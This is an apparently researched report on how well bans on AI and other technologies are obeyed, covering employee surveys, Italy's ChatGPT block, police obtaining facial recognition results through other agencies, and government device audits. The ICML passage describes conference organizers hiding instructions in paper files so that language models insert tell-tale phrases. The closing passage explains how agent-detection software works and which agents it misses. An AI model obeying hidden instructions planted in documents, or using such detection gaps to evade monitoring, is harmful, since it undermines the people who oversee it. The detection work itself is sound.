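Many employees don't know their employer's AI rules. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organization, asked 65 staff about its AI policy. Forty-one were not aware of any policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and only six said they knew it and followed it. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees who use AI had done so at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Answers to survey questions about what company policy permits are therefore partly guesses. Some employees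 will report breaking rules that don't exist, while others will leave out violations they don't know they committed.

Survey results also depend on the mix of respondents. In TrustedTech's survey, decision-makers were about twice as likely as other staff to use shadow AI. If those rates held everywhere, a survey with equal numbers of both groups would find that 48% of respondents used shadow AI, while one in which a fifth were decision-makers would find 38%.

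Sponsors may also have an interest in the result, because a high figure helps to sell their products and services. BlackFog sells products that stop data from leaving a company, and PagerDuty's article recommends moving staff to "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". KPMG sells advice on AI, although the Melbourne researchers say they ran their study independently. But Lenovo also sells to IT departments, and its figure is among the lowest, so sponsorship can't explain the whole spread of figures.

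The best recent independent study, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), reports managers' impressions rather than a measured rate of rule-breaking. Researchers at Australia's national science agency interviewed managers at 27 communications, energy and water companies. Managers at 26 of them reported shadow AI, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. The manager who reported none credited early, comprehensive blocking of unapproved AI tools, but may have missed some use, because blocking would not stop anyone from using AI on a phone.

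The surveys are good evidence that a large minority of office workers, and possibly a majority in big companies, have used AI in ways they thought their employer didn't allow, but they are much weaker evidence about bans.

### Do staff obey an outright ban?

Gillespie and colleagues compared employees under different policies. Breaking policy, for example by uploading company information to public AI tools, was most common where the employer had banned generative AI.

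| What employees said about their employer's policy | Share reporting such behavior |
|---|---|
| It bans generative AI | 67% |
| It guides the use of generative AI | 56% |
| They don't know whether there is one | 38% |
| There is none | 33% |

The researchers concluded that "outright bans may be ineffective". They may be right, but the comparison is poor evidence because it covers only employees who use AI. Staff who obey a ban by giving up AI are not counted, so those who are counted under a ban are mostly the ones who disobeyed it.

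Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. At the first, which has only guidelines, 75 people use AI and 42 of them (56%) break the rules. At the second, which has a ban, 30 people use AI and 20 of them (67%) break the rules. The company with the ban has a higher percentage of rule-breakers among its AI users, but less than half as many rule-breakers in total. The headcounts are invented to match the survey's percentages, and the survey doesn't show whether real companies look like this.

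A ban can also result from rule-breaking. Bello and Hastings (2026) recount in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* that before Samsung banned ChatGPT in 2023, it had allowed the tool, and within about 20 days three engineers had given it source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting. A survey taken a month later would have counted the three as employees who had uploaded sensitive data at a company with a ban, although they did so while ChatGPT was allowed. The case is often cited in discussions of bans, but it shows why a company might want a ban, not whether staff obeyed it.

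TrustedTech asked employees directly about a ban, and nearly a third said they would keep using AI tools even if workplace rules prohibited it and they risked disciplinary action. About two thirds did not say they would defy a ban. The real share who would defy one might be lower than a third, because it is easier to say in a survey that you would break a rule than to break it.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found more defiance. Of the eight participants whose companies prohibited generative AI, five admitted to using it secretly. Three participants had used it on a personal laptop to protect themselves. One person with some authority over other staff had ignored those colleagues' AI use several times and expected to do so again.

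These employees had unusually strong reasons to use AI. It could describe a diagram that a colleague had sent, or find a missing bracket on line 998 of a program that they would otherwise have had to check character by character with a screen reader. Five in eight is therefore probably too high for office workers in general, and eight people are too few to estimate a rate. But the study reports what people under a ban said they had done, which most of the large surveys do not.

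### What people do after being asked not to use AI

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can look at the work itself. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave a summarizing task to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid jobs, and estimated that 33 to 46% of them used a language model for it.

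The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to reduce crowd workers' use of language models. The researchers asked 720 workers on another platform, Prolific, to summarize a medical abstract, and randomly divided them into nine groups. Some groups received no instruction about AI, some a hint that the researchers wanted human writing, and some a direct request not to use a language model. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some groups, either by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste. They then estimated AI use with a program trained to tell human summaries from machine-written ones.

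| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request alone reduced estimated use by less than four percentage points, which could be chance in groups of about 80 people. Combined with either hurdle, it cut use by more than 40%, but almost one worker in six still used a model. Honest workers also did slightly worse after a direct request. Among summaries that the program classed as human, those written after the request contained fewer of the abstract's key terms.

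A request with no penalty is much weaker than an employer's ban, and crowd workers have no career at the company to lose. They are also paid by the task, which rewards speed. The experiment supports the claim that a rule works better when breaking it takes effort, but it is weaker evidence of how many employees would break one.

ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, caught reviewers breaking a rule against AI, as its organizers confirm in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers worked under one of two policies. The strict one prohibited language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the strict one. Even so, the organizers found that 506 reviewers under the strict policy had used a model in 795 reviews.

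They rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions. These belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing in return for having their own work considered. (The first version of the announcement wrongly tied the papers to all 506.)

To catch the reviewers, the organizers hid an instruction in each paper's file that a person would not see but a language model would read. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. A person then checked every review that contained the phrases. The organizers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

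The method missed many other violations. It caught reviewers only if they gave the file to a model and left the planted phrases in their review, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those under the permissive policy. If half of all reviews fell under the strict policy, the detected rate there would be about 2%.

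The ICML case is hard to blame on a lack of alternatives, since these reviewers had chosen the strict policy or said they would accept either. Many of the 506 reviewers may have broken the policy only once or twice. Only 51 had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Two economists used the block to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool. They used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of software developers in Italy and nearby countries before and after the block. If output changed in Italy but not elsewhere, the block was a likely cause.

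Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper on Italy's ChatGPT block, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), became known for finding that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. The figure referred to software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. On a typical day, about 2.4% of them published a release, and the block cut that to roughly 1.2%. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did the output of developers who listed no organization.

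The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which uses more than 36,000 developers instead of about 8,000, adds Spain to the comparison and measures output differently. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' code, although the Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's coding mistakes had been slowing them down. The claim that the ban halved output should be quoted only with this correction.

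Both versions found signs that Italians tried to get around the block. According to the 2023 paper, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

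The 2023 paper suggested that output recovered because developers had found ways around the block. But the later version found no overall fall in output, so there may have been little to recover from. Developers could also switch to other AI tools that were still available in Italy, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, without evading the block. The search data covers the whole country, not just people at work, and many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices. The data is good evidence that a ban makes some people look for a way around it, but it is unknown how many of them then used ChatGPT for their jobs.

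### Do bans push use out of sight?

Critics often say that bans only drive AI use underground, which could mean that secret use increases or that bans achieve nothing else. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI openly and ten use it secretly. After a ban, five still use it openly and 25 use it secretly. Secret use has more than doubled, but total use has fallen from 70 people to 30, so the ban has worked if the company wanted less AI use. Whether the company is safer depends on what the 25 secret users are doing with its data.

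The crowd-worker experiment gives some support to the idea that a ban changes what people admit more than what they do. Veselovsky and colleagues asked the workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. In the groups with no hurdle, a direct request not to use AI cut the share who admitted using it from 15.8% to 3.0%, while estimated use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. In the groups that could not copy and paste, however, admissions rose from 4.9% to 9.1% with a direct request. The groups were small, so both changes may be partly noise. The experiment shows more clearly that many people lie about AI use or leave it out. Of the 31 workers who left strong evidence of it, such as text copied from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

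Surveys suggest that workers often hide their AI use even without a ban. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk being refused. A third of those who used AI for work would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% would hide it because of restrictive policies or fear of what colleagues would think. Whatever its policy, an employer cannot see what employees do in personal accounts. Bello and Hastings describe a community bank that told US regulators in 2026 that an employee had used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application.

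Bello and Hastings also built the model that people cite for the claim that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. It describes five levels of control over staff who use personal AI accounts, with a ban as the lowest. One of its main measures is the share of recommended protections that an organization can't enforce. They calculate it as

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × c),

where c is the share of seven kinds of technical control that the organization has in place, such as software that blocks AI websites or stops confidential files from leaving the network. They define the lowest level as a ban with no technical controls, so c is zero and the gap stays at 0.77. At the highest level c is 1, and the gap falls to about 0.08.

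The result therefore follows from the definition. The model has no term for employees who stop using AI because their employer told them to, so it can't show whether anyone obeys a ban. A ban with a website filter would have one of the seven controls, and by the same formula its gap would be about 0.67. The starting gap of 0.77 depends on assuming that only a quarter of the usual protections work on personal accounts. Raising that share from 15% to 40% lowers the starting gap from 0.86 to 0.63, but it can't reverse the ranking of the levels. The model is still reasonable support for the claim that a ban with none of these controls leaves an organization exposed if staff ignore it.

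A proposed laboratory test would simulate a company and its employees. It could show how much data the controls would catch, but not how often real employees would obey a ban, because the simulated employees follow a script.

A direct test would have to compare real staff under a ban with similar staff who are not under one. A large company could introduce the ban in some departments a few months before others, in random order. It would need to measure AI use before and after the ban, including on personal devices, and to separate open use from secret use. Network records would capture some of the open use. To estimate the rest, researchers could give half the staff a list of four harmless activities and the other half the same list plus "used a banned AI tool", and ask only how many items applied. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of staff who had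 used a banned tool, without requiring anyone to admit it.

The study would need about 350 people in each group to detect a fall in use from 40% to 30%, even if everyone answered honestly, and several times as many if it used the list method. It would also have to record what staff put into the tools, because 10 people pasting customer records into a private account can do more harm than 50 asking for help wording an email. And the company would have to promise not to punish anyone for what the researchers found, which few employers are likely to do while they are trying to enforce a ban.

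## How do agencies get results from a banned system through another organization?

Someone who can't use a banned tool can sometimes ask a person in another organization to use it for them. In this use by proxy, the organization under the ban only sends a question and receives the answer. It doesn't run the system or own a product that contains it, so a search of its software will find nothing.

The best evidence comes from American police forces and facial recognition, which compares a photo of a face with a database and returns the closest matches. The technology is worse at identifying people of color, and it has contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests. In the Washington Post, MacMillan (2024) cited a trade group's count of 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted to stop their police from using it. Neighboring forces, state police and federal agencies mostly kept it.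 When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, a council member called it "window dressing" for this reason. The city's police say they don't use the technology.

### San Francisco and Austin

MacMillan found that San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five face searches after the city's ban took effect in 2019, and that none produced a match. Two officers made the requests in 2020 and 2021 while looking for suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. The requests went to a fusion center, where police agencies share intelligence, and to the police in nearby Daly City. A San Francisco police spokesman said that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. Internal investigators examined all five, but the spokesman would not say whether anyone was disciplined.

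Austin banned facial recognition in June 2020. Between May 2022 and January 2024, its officers received at least 13 search results from the police in Leander, a suburb that subscribed to Clearview AI, a company with a database of billions of images copied from websites. Austin officers asked for at least six of these searches by email. In at least seven other cases, it isn't clear whether they asked. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whose name Austin detectives shared with each other.

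The Post did not count Austin's matches, but some searches did produce them. One officer replied, "That's him! Thank you very much." Two of the men the searches identified were awaiting trial when the article appeared. Austin's police department said neither it nor the city had authorized the searches, and promised to review them.

Clearview prohibited customers from sharing their access with other agencies. In 2023 it also told customers it would restrict a feature for exporting results, partly because untrained recipients might make more mistakes. The Leander officer seems to have got around this by pasting images into emails.

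Both cities' figures are minimums because they could easily leave out requests made by phone. San Francisco's figures come from an annual report that the police must file on their own surveillance, and Austin's come from emails and confidential sources.

Officers may get a search done without asking for one. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said the police commonly sent other agencies fliers with suspects' photos, knowing that someone might run a facial recognition search and send back the result. The police department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Police elsewhere sometimes run such photos on their own initiative. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports that Miami's police assigned two detectives to run searches on photos the FBI had posted of rioters at the US Capitol. That makes Boudin's account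 plausible, but it isn't evidence that San Francisco's officers were counting on such help.

The Post's article did not lead either city to drop its ban. Austin's council went further in 2026 and approved an ordinance on surveillance technology in general. It requires city departments to list the technology they already have, get rid of anything that doesn't comply and seek approval before using more, Bradshaw reported for City Cast Austin. But a list of the city's own tools would not have included Leander's Clearview account.

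### New Orleans and the private cameras

In November 2020, New Orleans gave an accurate but misleading answer to a records request, stating that its police department "does not employ facial recognition software". Detectives had a formal procedure for asking the state police to run searches, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*. The police superintendent at the time, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known about it. He also compared the technology to publishing a suspect's photo and waiting for tips from the public, who can misidentify people too.

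The council banned facial recognition that December but allowed it again in 2022 for certain violent crimes. Officers had to send their images to a fusion center, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. So even when the search was legal, officers got the results through another organization. The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) set out guidelines for "requesting access" to the software.

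Some officers found this route too slow and used a faster one, according to Ars Technica's *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition yet*, which summarizes a May 2025 Post investigation. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them can recognize faces. Lagarde and a colleague entered the people to look for, and when a camera found a possible match, an app alerted officers' phones. The officers had signed up individually, and Project NOLA had no contract with the city, as Lagarde confirmed in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025).

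The Post found that the cameras played a role in dozens of arrests over about two years. The police left all of these arrests out of their mandatory reports to the council, and at least four of the people arrested faced charges only for nonviolent crimes. Officers could act on a match without an examiner confirming it, so the unofficial route was probably riskier than the one the council had approved.

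Whether the alerts were illegal depends on who was using the technology. The 2022 rules "assume it's the police doing the searching" (The Marshall Project, 2025), but here a private group did the searching and the police received the result. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not allow live facial recognition by an outside party. Her reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since having two examiners check matches would be pointless if officers could get unchecked ones from someone else.

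On 8 April 2025 the new superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA by email to turn off the alerts until she was sure they were legal, according to Reason. The state police and federal agencies kept receiving alerts. In May ten inmates escaped from the city's jail, and the state police sent Project NOLA their details. The cameras found two of them within ten minutes, and the resulting alert led to one arrest. Kirkpatrick said her department had used facial recognition that day to identify an escapee. If she meant the same match, the city's police benefited from the system through the state police five weeks after pausing it.

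Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the rules. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that a council member withdrew the proposed ordinance in August 2025 and later said it needed more study.

Officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025, according to emails described in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). In one, Lagarde told a detective he had "reactivated your account". Matthew Wollenweber, the privacy researcher who obtained the emails, said the department had never ordered its officers to stop. That is compatible with the pause, because Kirkpatrick's email went to the supplier and concerned automatic alerts, so officers could still write to Lagarde for a search.

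Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the program, and he is only inferring from the emails that it continued into 2026. But the emails are much better evidence than the anonymous accounts behind many other cases of residual use. When Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers, the department dismissed them, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. San Francisco's police had conceded that their own requests did count as use.

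### A fire marshal in New York

New York's police department has its own facial recognition system, but its policy prohibits comparing a suspect's photo with images from outside its photo repository, which rules out Clearview. The city's fire department has had access to Clearview since December 2022, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025).

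A police detective investigating an alleged assault by a protester got help from a fire marshal, who ran a photo through Clearview and found pictures of the man from high school. After the arrest, the marshal wrote to the detective, "Good work. Glad you grabbed him," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*.

Judge Valentina Morales dismissed the case in June 2025. She found that the police had clearly violated their own policy and had relied on the fire department to do "what the NYPD could not", according to the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represent defendants. Unlike the New Orleans department, she treated the police as responsible for a search that someone else ran. The ruling concerned one prosecution and an internal policy, so it doesn't settle what other cities' ordinances mean.

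The Legal Aid Society sued the fire department for its records and asked the city's inspector general to investigate. Legal Aid argued that working through the fire department let the police sidestep a city law on disclosing surveillance. In February 2026 the police revised their facial recognition policy to comply with an amended version of that law.

### The FBI and NSO's tracking tool

In the police cases, the officers who asked for a search knew what they were asking for, but the FBI says it didn't know that a contractor was using a blacklisted company's spyware on its behalf.

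In November 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli maker of spyware that governments had used against journalists and activists. The blacklisting effectively barred American companies from doing business with NSO. Days later, Riva Networks, a government contractor based in New Jersey, completed a deal for Landmark, an NSO tool that could locate people in Mexico without their knowledge, according to a New York Times report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Riva bought the tool under the name Cleopatra Holdings, and its chief executive used a pseudonym, Gizmodo reported.

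When the Times revealed the deal in April 2023, the White House said it had not known about it and asked the FBI to find out which agency was involved. The FBI found that it was the agency involved. It had given Riva several Mexican phone numbers that it believed drug dealers and fugitives were using, and had asked the company to locate the phones. According to the bureau's account, summarized by 9to5Mac, the FBI thought Riva was using its own tool, and Riva then switched to Landmark. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, ended the contract after the bureau learned of the switch in late April.

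So Riva knew what it had bought, and the White House very likely didn't. What the FBI knew is less certain, because the claim that Riva misled it comes from the bureau itself. Before the blacklisting, the FBI had bought a version of Pegasus, NSO's best-known spyware, with Riva's help and under the same cover name. The FBI therefore had an obvious reason to ask Riva how it was finding the phones, though this history doesn't show that anyone at the bureau knew about Landmark.

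The blacklist applied most directly to Riva, which had signed the deal with NSO. The FBI had only received locations. If the FBI's account is true, it did not know it was requesting results from NSO's tools, so even a rule against doing that would not have stopped it.

### Banning the system or banning its output

If a ban covers only owning or operating a system, an agency can still get the system's output from another organization that has it. Several cities anticipated this and banned the output too. San Francisco's original ordinance covered "any information obtained from Face Recognition Technology", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) and New Orleans' 2020 ban had similar wording. A proposal in the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance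 Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) was stricter about results that an agency receives without requesting them.

| Rule | Is the output covered? | What happens to results that nobody requested? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, current code | Yes, with a qualification about city-issued devices | The department may use them if it logs them in its annual report |
| Austin, 2020 | Yes, for policing and surveillance | The city manager has to approve them, and the council and public have to hear about them promptly |
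| New Orleans, 2020 (loosened in 2022) | Yes | The city may use them if it neither requested the search nor knew of it |
| Berkeley, 2019 proposal | Yes | The city has to destroy every copy and may not use them |

Leander sent at least seven results without a clear request. Austin's rule did not allow these unless the city manager approved, while San Francisco's would probably have allowed them if the police had reported them.

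San Francisco also weakened its wording in December 2019. Its Administrative Code now refers to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and a lawyer could argue that this excludes a match made on Daly City's computers. But the five requests were probably illegal, as the police themselves said, because the code excuses accidental receipt of a match only if the department didn't request it. That condition would make little sense if officers were free to request outside searches.

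San Francisco and Austin had both banned facial recognition output and officers requested it anyway, so the wording of the bans was not the main weakness. Such a rule is hard to enforce because the output can be as little as a name. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, MacMillan found, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it, because police treat a match as a lead rather than evidence. Once officers have a name, they can look for a matching tattoo or a video of the suspect in the same clothes, and build the case on that.

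A strict rule on output can also force police to discard useful leads. Mike Sena runs the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center that sends police any lead it finds. He told the Post that if his analysts identified a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". Berkeley's proposal would have required the city to destroy that lead, though a detective who had already read the name would still know it.

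The organization that runs the system has the best chance of noticing use by proxy, because it can keep a log of searches. In May 2026 San Francisco's police audited their database of license plate readings and found 299 searches that Sena's center had made over about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies. They cut off the center's access (Zhou 2026, *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*). San Francisco could do this because the database was its own, but it has no such log of the face searches that other agencies run for its officers.

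Text from a language model is even harder to trace than a face match. The photos that Leander sent were obviously search results, but an intelligence summary drafted with Claude looks like any other summary. If intelligence agencies used Anthropic's models as widely as the administration official told Axios they did, military offices that had stopped using Claude could have kept receiving reports written with its help, without requesting them or knowing that Claude was involved.

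## Which bans have held, and what enforced them?

The facial recognition bans depended on individual officers not asking for a search, whereas the US ban on TikTok on government devices depended mainly on settings that IT staff could apply to thousands of phones at once. Auditors later tested those settings at the tax agency, so there is better evidence on this ban than on most.

### TikTok at the tax agency

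Congress banned TikTok from government devices in December 2022 because of the security risks of its Chinese ownership. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *No TikTok on Government Devices Implementation Guidance* (2023) gave agencies 30 days from 27 February to find TikTok on their devices, remove it, prevent new installations and block internet traffic to it. Agency heads could grant exemptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, but could not exempt a whole agency.

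The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) blocked TikTok on 6,300 mobile devices in October 2022, before the law existed, according to *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Managers said they had always blocked it on computers. In June 2023 the auditors tested devices at offices in Kentucky, Maryland and Texas and confirmed that the block worked for everyone outside the criminal investigation division.

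That division manages its own phones with software from a different vendor. More than 2,800 of those phones could open TikTok's website, and about 900 of the division's employees could reach the site from their computers through another company's software. In May 2023 the division's chief told staff to find and remove TikTok, but by August the division had neither blocked access nor requested an exemption.

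The auditors also found 23 devices in the communications office that could access TikTok. The office used them to monitor social media, and the IRS had left them out of its management software because they didn't connect to its network. After the auditors raised the problem in May, the IRS told the users to stop searching TikTok and got written confirmation that none of them had the app. In August it added the devices to the software, which blocked the site.

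About three in ten of the agency's mobile devices could still reach TikTok months after the deadline, if the 6,300 devices don't include the investigators' phones, which seems likely. The auditors checked whether devices could open TikTok, but their report doesn't say whether anyone had opened it. Officials in the division said investigators didn't need TikTok on their phones because they had another way to view it. If so, many of the 2,800 phones may never have been used to visit the site, and the audit doesn't show whether the division ignored the ban or obeyed it without a block.

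The officials also argued that the 900 computer users needed no exemption, because the other company's software kept IRS machines from connecting to TikTok directly. That argument is reasonable if the ban is meant to stop TikTok's owner, ByteDance, from collecting data from government computers, but weaker if it is meant to keep staff off TikTok.

The IRS refused to block the investigators' phones and promised a process for granting exemptions by January 2024, ten months late. In September 2024 it was looking for a way to let some staff use TikTok to counter tax scams, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Seeks to Bypass TikTok Ban to Fight Tax Scams, Fallacies* (2024). The commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Bloomberg Law that the exemption process "has not yet been resolved". TIGTA's entry on the federal oversight website shows that two of the auditors' six recommendations were still open as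 of February 2026. One concerned the 900 computer users, and the other concerned staff who use their own phones for work. The recommendation to block the investigators' phones was no longer open, but the IRS had rejected it, so its status doesn't show that the phones were blocked.

About 770 people were using their own phones for IRS work in 2023. OMB told the auditors that the ban covered those phones too. IRS officials replied that dictating what people did on their personal devices would violate those people's constitutional rights.

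Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, complained in June 2024 that the ban kept the agency from seeing bad tax advice on TikTok and responding to it, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Her complaint is weak evidence that the ban was working, at least in her part of the agency.

### The missing contract clause

The IRS did much worse with its contractors. From June 2023, federal contracts had to include a clause prohibiting contractors from using TikTok in government work. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2024) reports that auditors checked 216 contract documents the IRS had signed between 2 June and 16 August, and 118 lacked the clause. It was missing from 42% of new contracts and solicitations and from 94% of modifications that extended existing contracts.

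The procurement office agreed that 98 of the 118 documents without the clause should have included it, and blamed either the timing of the new rule or forgetful contracting officers. It disputed the other 20 because their industry codes weren't on a Treasury list of contracts likely to involve TikTok. The auditors pointed out that the list was never meant to be complete. Even by the office's own count, 45% of all the documents reviewed wrongly lacked the clause.

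A missing clause doesn't show that a contractor used TikTok, and the procurement office said it had found no contracts that involved the app. But the two audits show that the method of enforcement matters a lot. An administrator can block a site on 6,300 devices with one change to the management software, while an officer has to remember to include a clause in every contract. The office's staff often left the clause out even after a briefing and an alert about it.

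Blocks have to be kept up to date, though. In May 2023 the Treasury listed 26 more sites and apps to block because of their links to ByteDance. When the auditors tried them two weeks later, IRS computers blocked all but one, but the agency's phones blocked only five. The IRS began fixing the gaps as soon as the auditors pointed them out.

### Pentagon phones with an open app store

The Pentagon also had management software on many of its phones, but set it up to let users install almost anything. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2023) found that staff used unapproved messaging services and downloaded other apps that put the department's information at risk. Investigators found apps for dating, fantasy football and dealing in luxury yachts, and two from a Chinese drone maker, according to DefenseScoop's *Military personnel used banned apps on DOD-issued mobile devices,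 IG finds*.

In many cases staff did not have to get around any controls. At least 26 parts of the department used a shared phone service with unrestricted access to public app stores. The agency running the service said some staff needed this access, such as those booking travel or on long deployments, but it gave it to all users. In late 2021 it put the number of users at more than 140,000.

Users couldn't easily tell which apps the department had approved, so many of the violations may have been honest mistakes. One official complained that parts of the department couldn't see what was on their own staff's phones and had to rely on the agency running the service to spot a dangerous app and find out who had downloaded it.

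The inspector general found the apps on the phones, so this evidence is closer to actual use than the TikTok audit's. But neither the public summary nor DefenseScoop gives a count of how many phones had them, so the two organizations' rates can't be compared. The phones had a system that could have enforced the rules. The inspector general recommended closing the public app stores to anyone without a justified need and giving managers a report at least every quarter on what their staff had downloaded.

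### Why contractors moved faster than the Pentagon

Some defense contractors stopped using Claude within days of Hegseth's announcement in February 2026. Ten J2 Ventures companies backed off Claude for defense work while still "in active processes to replace the service", Capital Brief reported. In mid-March, the Pentagon was still more than a month from beginning its own transition, according to Bloomberg Government.

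Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026) cited procurement and technology attorneys who expected contractors to remove Claude quickly, even though the ban might fail in court. One of them, Franklin Turner, said, "Regardless of the legal justification, I think the threat is the point", according to his firm, McCarter & English.

The threat works because a contractor could lose far more than it gains from using Claude. Suppose a firm makes $5 million a year in profit from defense contracts and Claude saves it $50,000 a year. The firm is better off dropping Claude if it sees more than a 1% chance that it would otherwise lose those contracts. With a good substitute, an even smaller chance would be enough. Managers can make that decision for the whole company and close every account it pays for. A Pentagon office can't lose the Pentagon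 as a customer. Its staff may fear for their careers, but each person decides separately whether to obey, and those who use Claude at home are unlikely to be caught.

Contractors probably moved faster than the Pentagon for other reasons besides fear. Hegseth's ban on their dealings with Anthropic was "effective immediately", as Taft quotes it, while the Pentagon had six months to replace Claude in its own systems. Some contractors also had a warning, since the Pentagon had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin two days before the ban about their reliance on Claude, Axios reported. A start-up that uses Claude through an ordinary commercial account can also switch models without the approvals that a classified network requires.

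There is also little evidence that contractors complied. Most of it comes from an investor speaking for its companies and from firms announcing their plans. Nobody has published a check of their systems. A firm that forbids Claude still has to get its employees to obey, and it may be no better at this than any other employer. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory was still asking its contractors to list every use of Anthropic's products, so it evidently didn't assume the contractors had removed them all in March.

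A threat can also make companies give up more than the law requires. Amodei said in March that the designation covered only Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A firm that wasn't sure he was right had a reason to drop Claude everywhere. By the time Judge Lin struck down the wider ban in August, contractors had faced the threat for months.

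### What monitoring software can see

Device-management software lets administrators control what staff can install and which sites they can visit, but only on enrolled devices. The 23 devices at the IRS had access because nobody had enrolled them.

Network monitoring covers any device whose traffic passes through the organization's network. It compares that traffic with a catalog of known services, such as Microsoft's, which lists more than 31,000 applications. Canale and Soulis point out that such a monitor can detect a connection to an AI company but can't identify the program that made it. An approved application and an employee's own script therefore look identical if they call the same model.

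Software on the device can connect the two. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published an evaluation of Agent Detector, their hourly Windows scanner. The scanner looks for evidence such as a connection to a known AI service, a program that runs commands while connected to one, and the settings files that AI tools leave behind. Its catalog covers 39 tools and 184 addresses or address ranges. It doesn't read prompts or documents, and it doesn't block anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge, and the notice returns after every scan while the agent remains.

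The catalog matters because behavior alone isn't enough to identify an agent. Installing ordinary software can also involve connecting to a remote service and running commands. To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents and chose nine harmless tasks. Three of the tasks ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple behavior-based detection rules wrongly flagged all three, along with a routine software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine tasks and found all 12 agents in at least three of five runs.

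These results probably overstate the program's accuracy. Canale and Soulis ran the tests on one workstation, scanned within seconds of starting each agent, and had already corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tests. Most of the synthetic agents also stayed connected the whole time, which real ones often don't. With so few tests, even a perfect score is statistically compatible with about a quarter of the program's alarms being false.

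In a separate test, the program scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, and found it 15 times. A single scan would usually miss such an agent, but repeated hourly scans would be more likely to find it. If each scan has an independent 37.5% chance of finding the agent, three scans while it is working would find it at least once 76% of the time, and eight scans would do so 98% of the time. Real scans may not be independent, so the actual chances could be lower.

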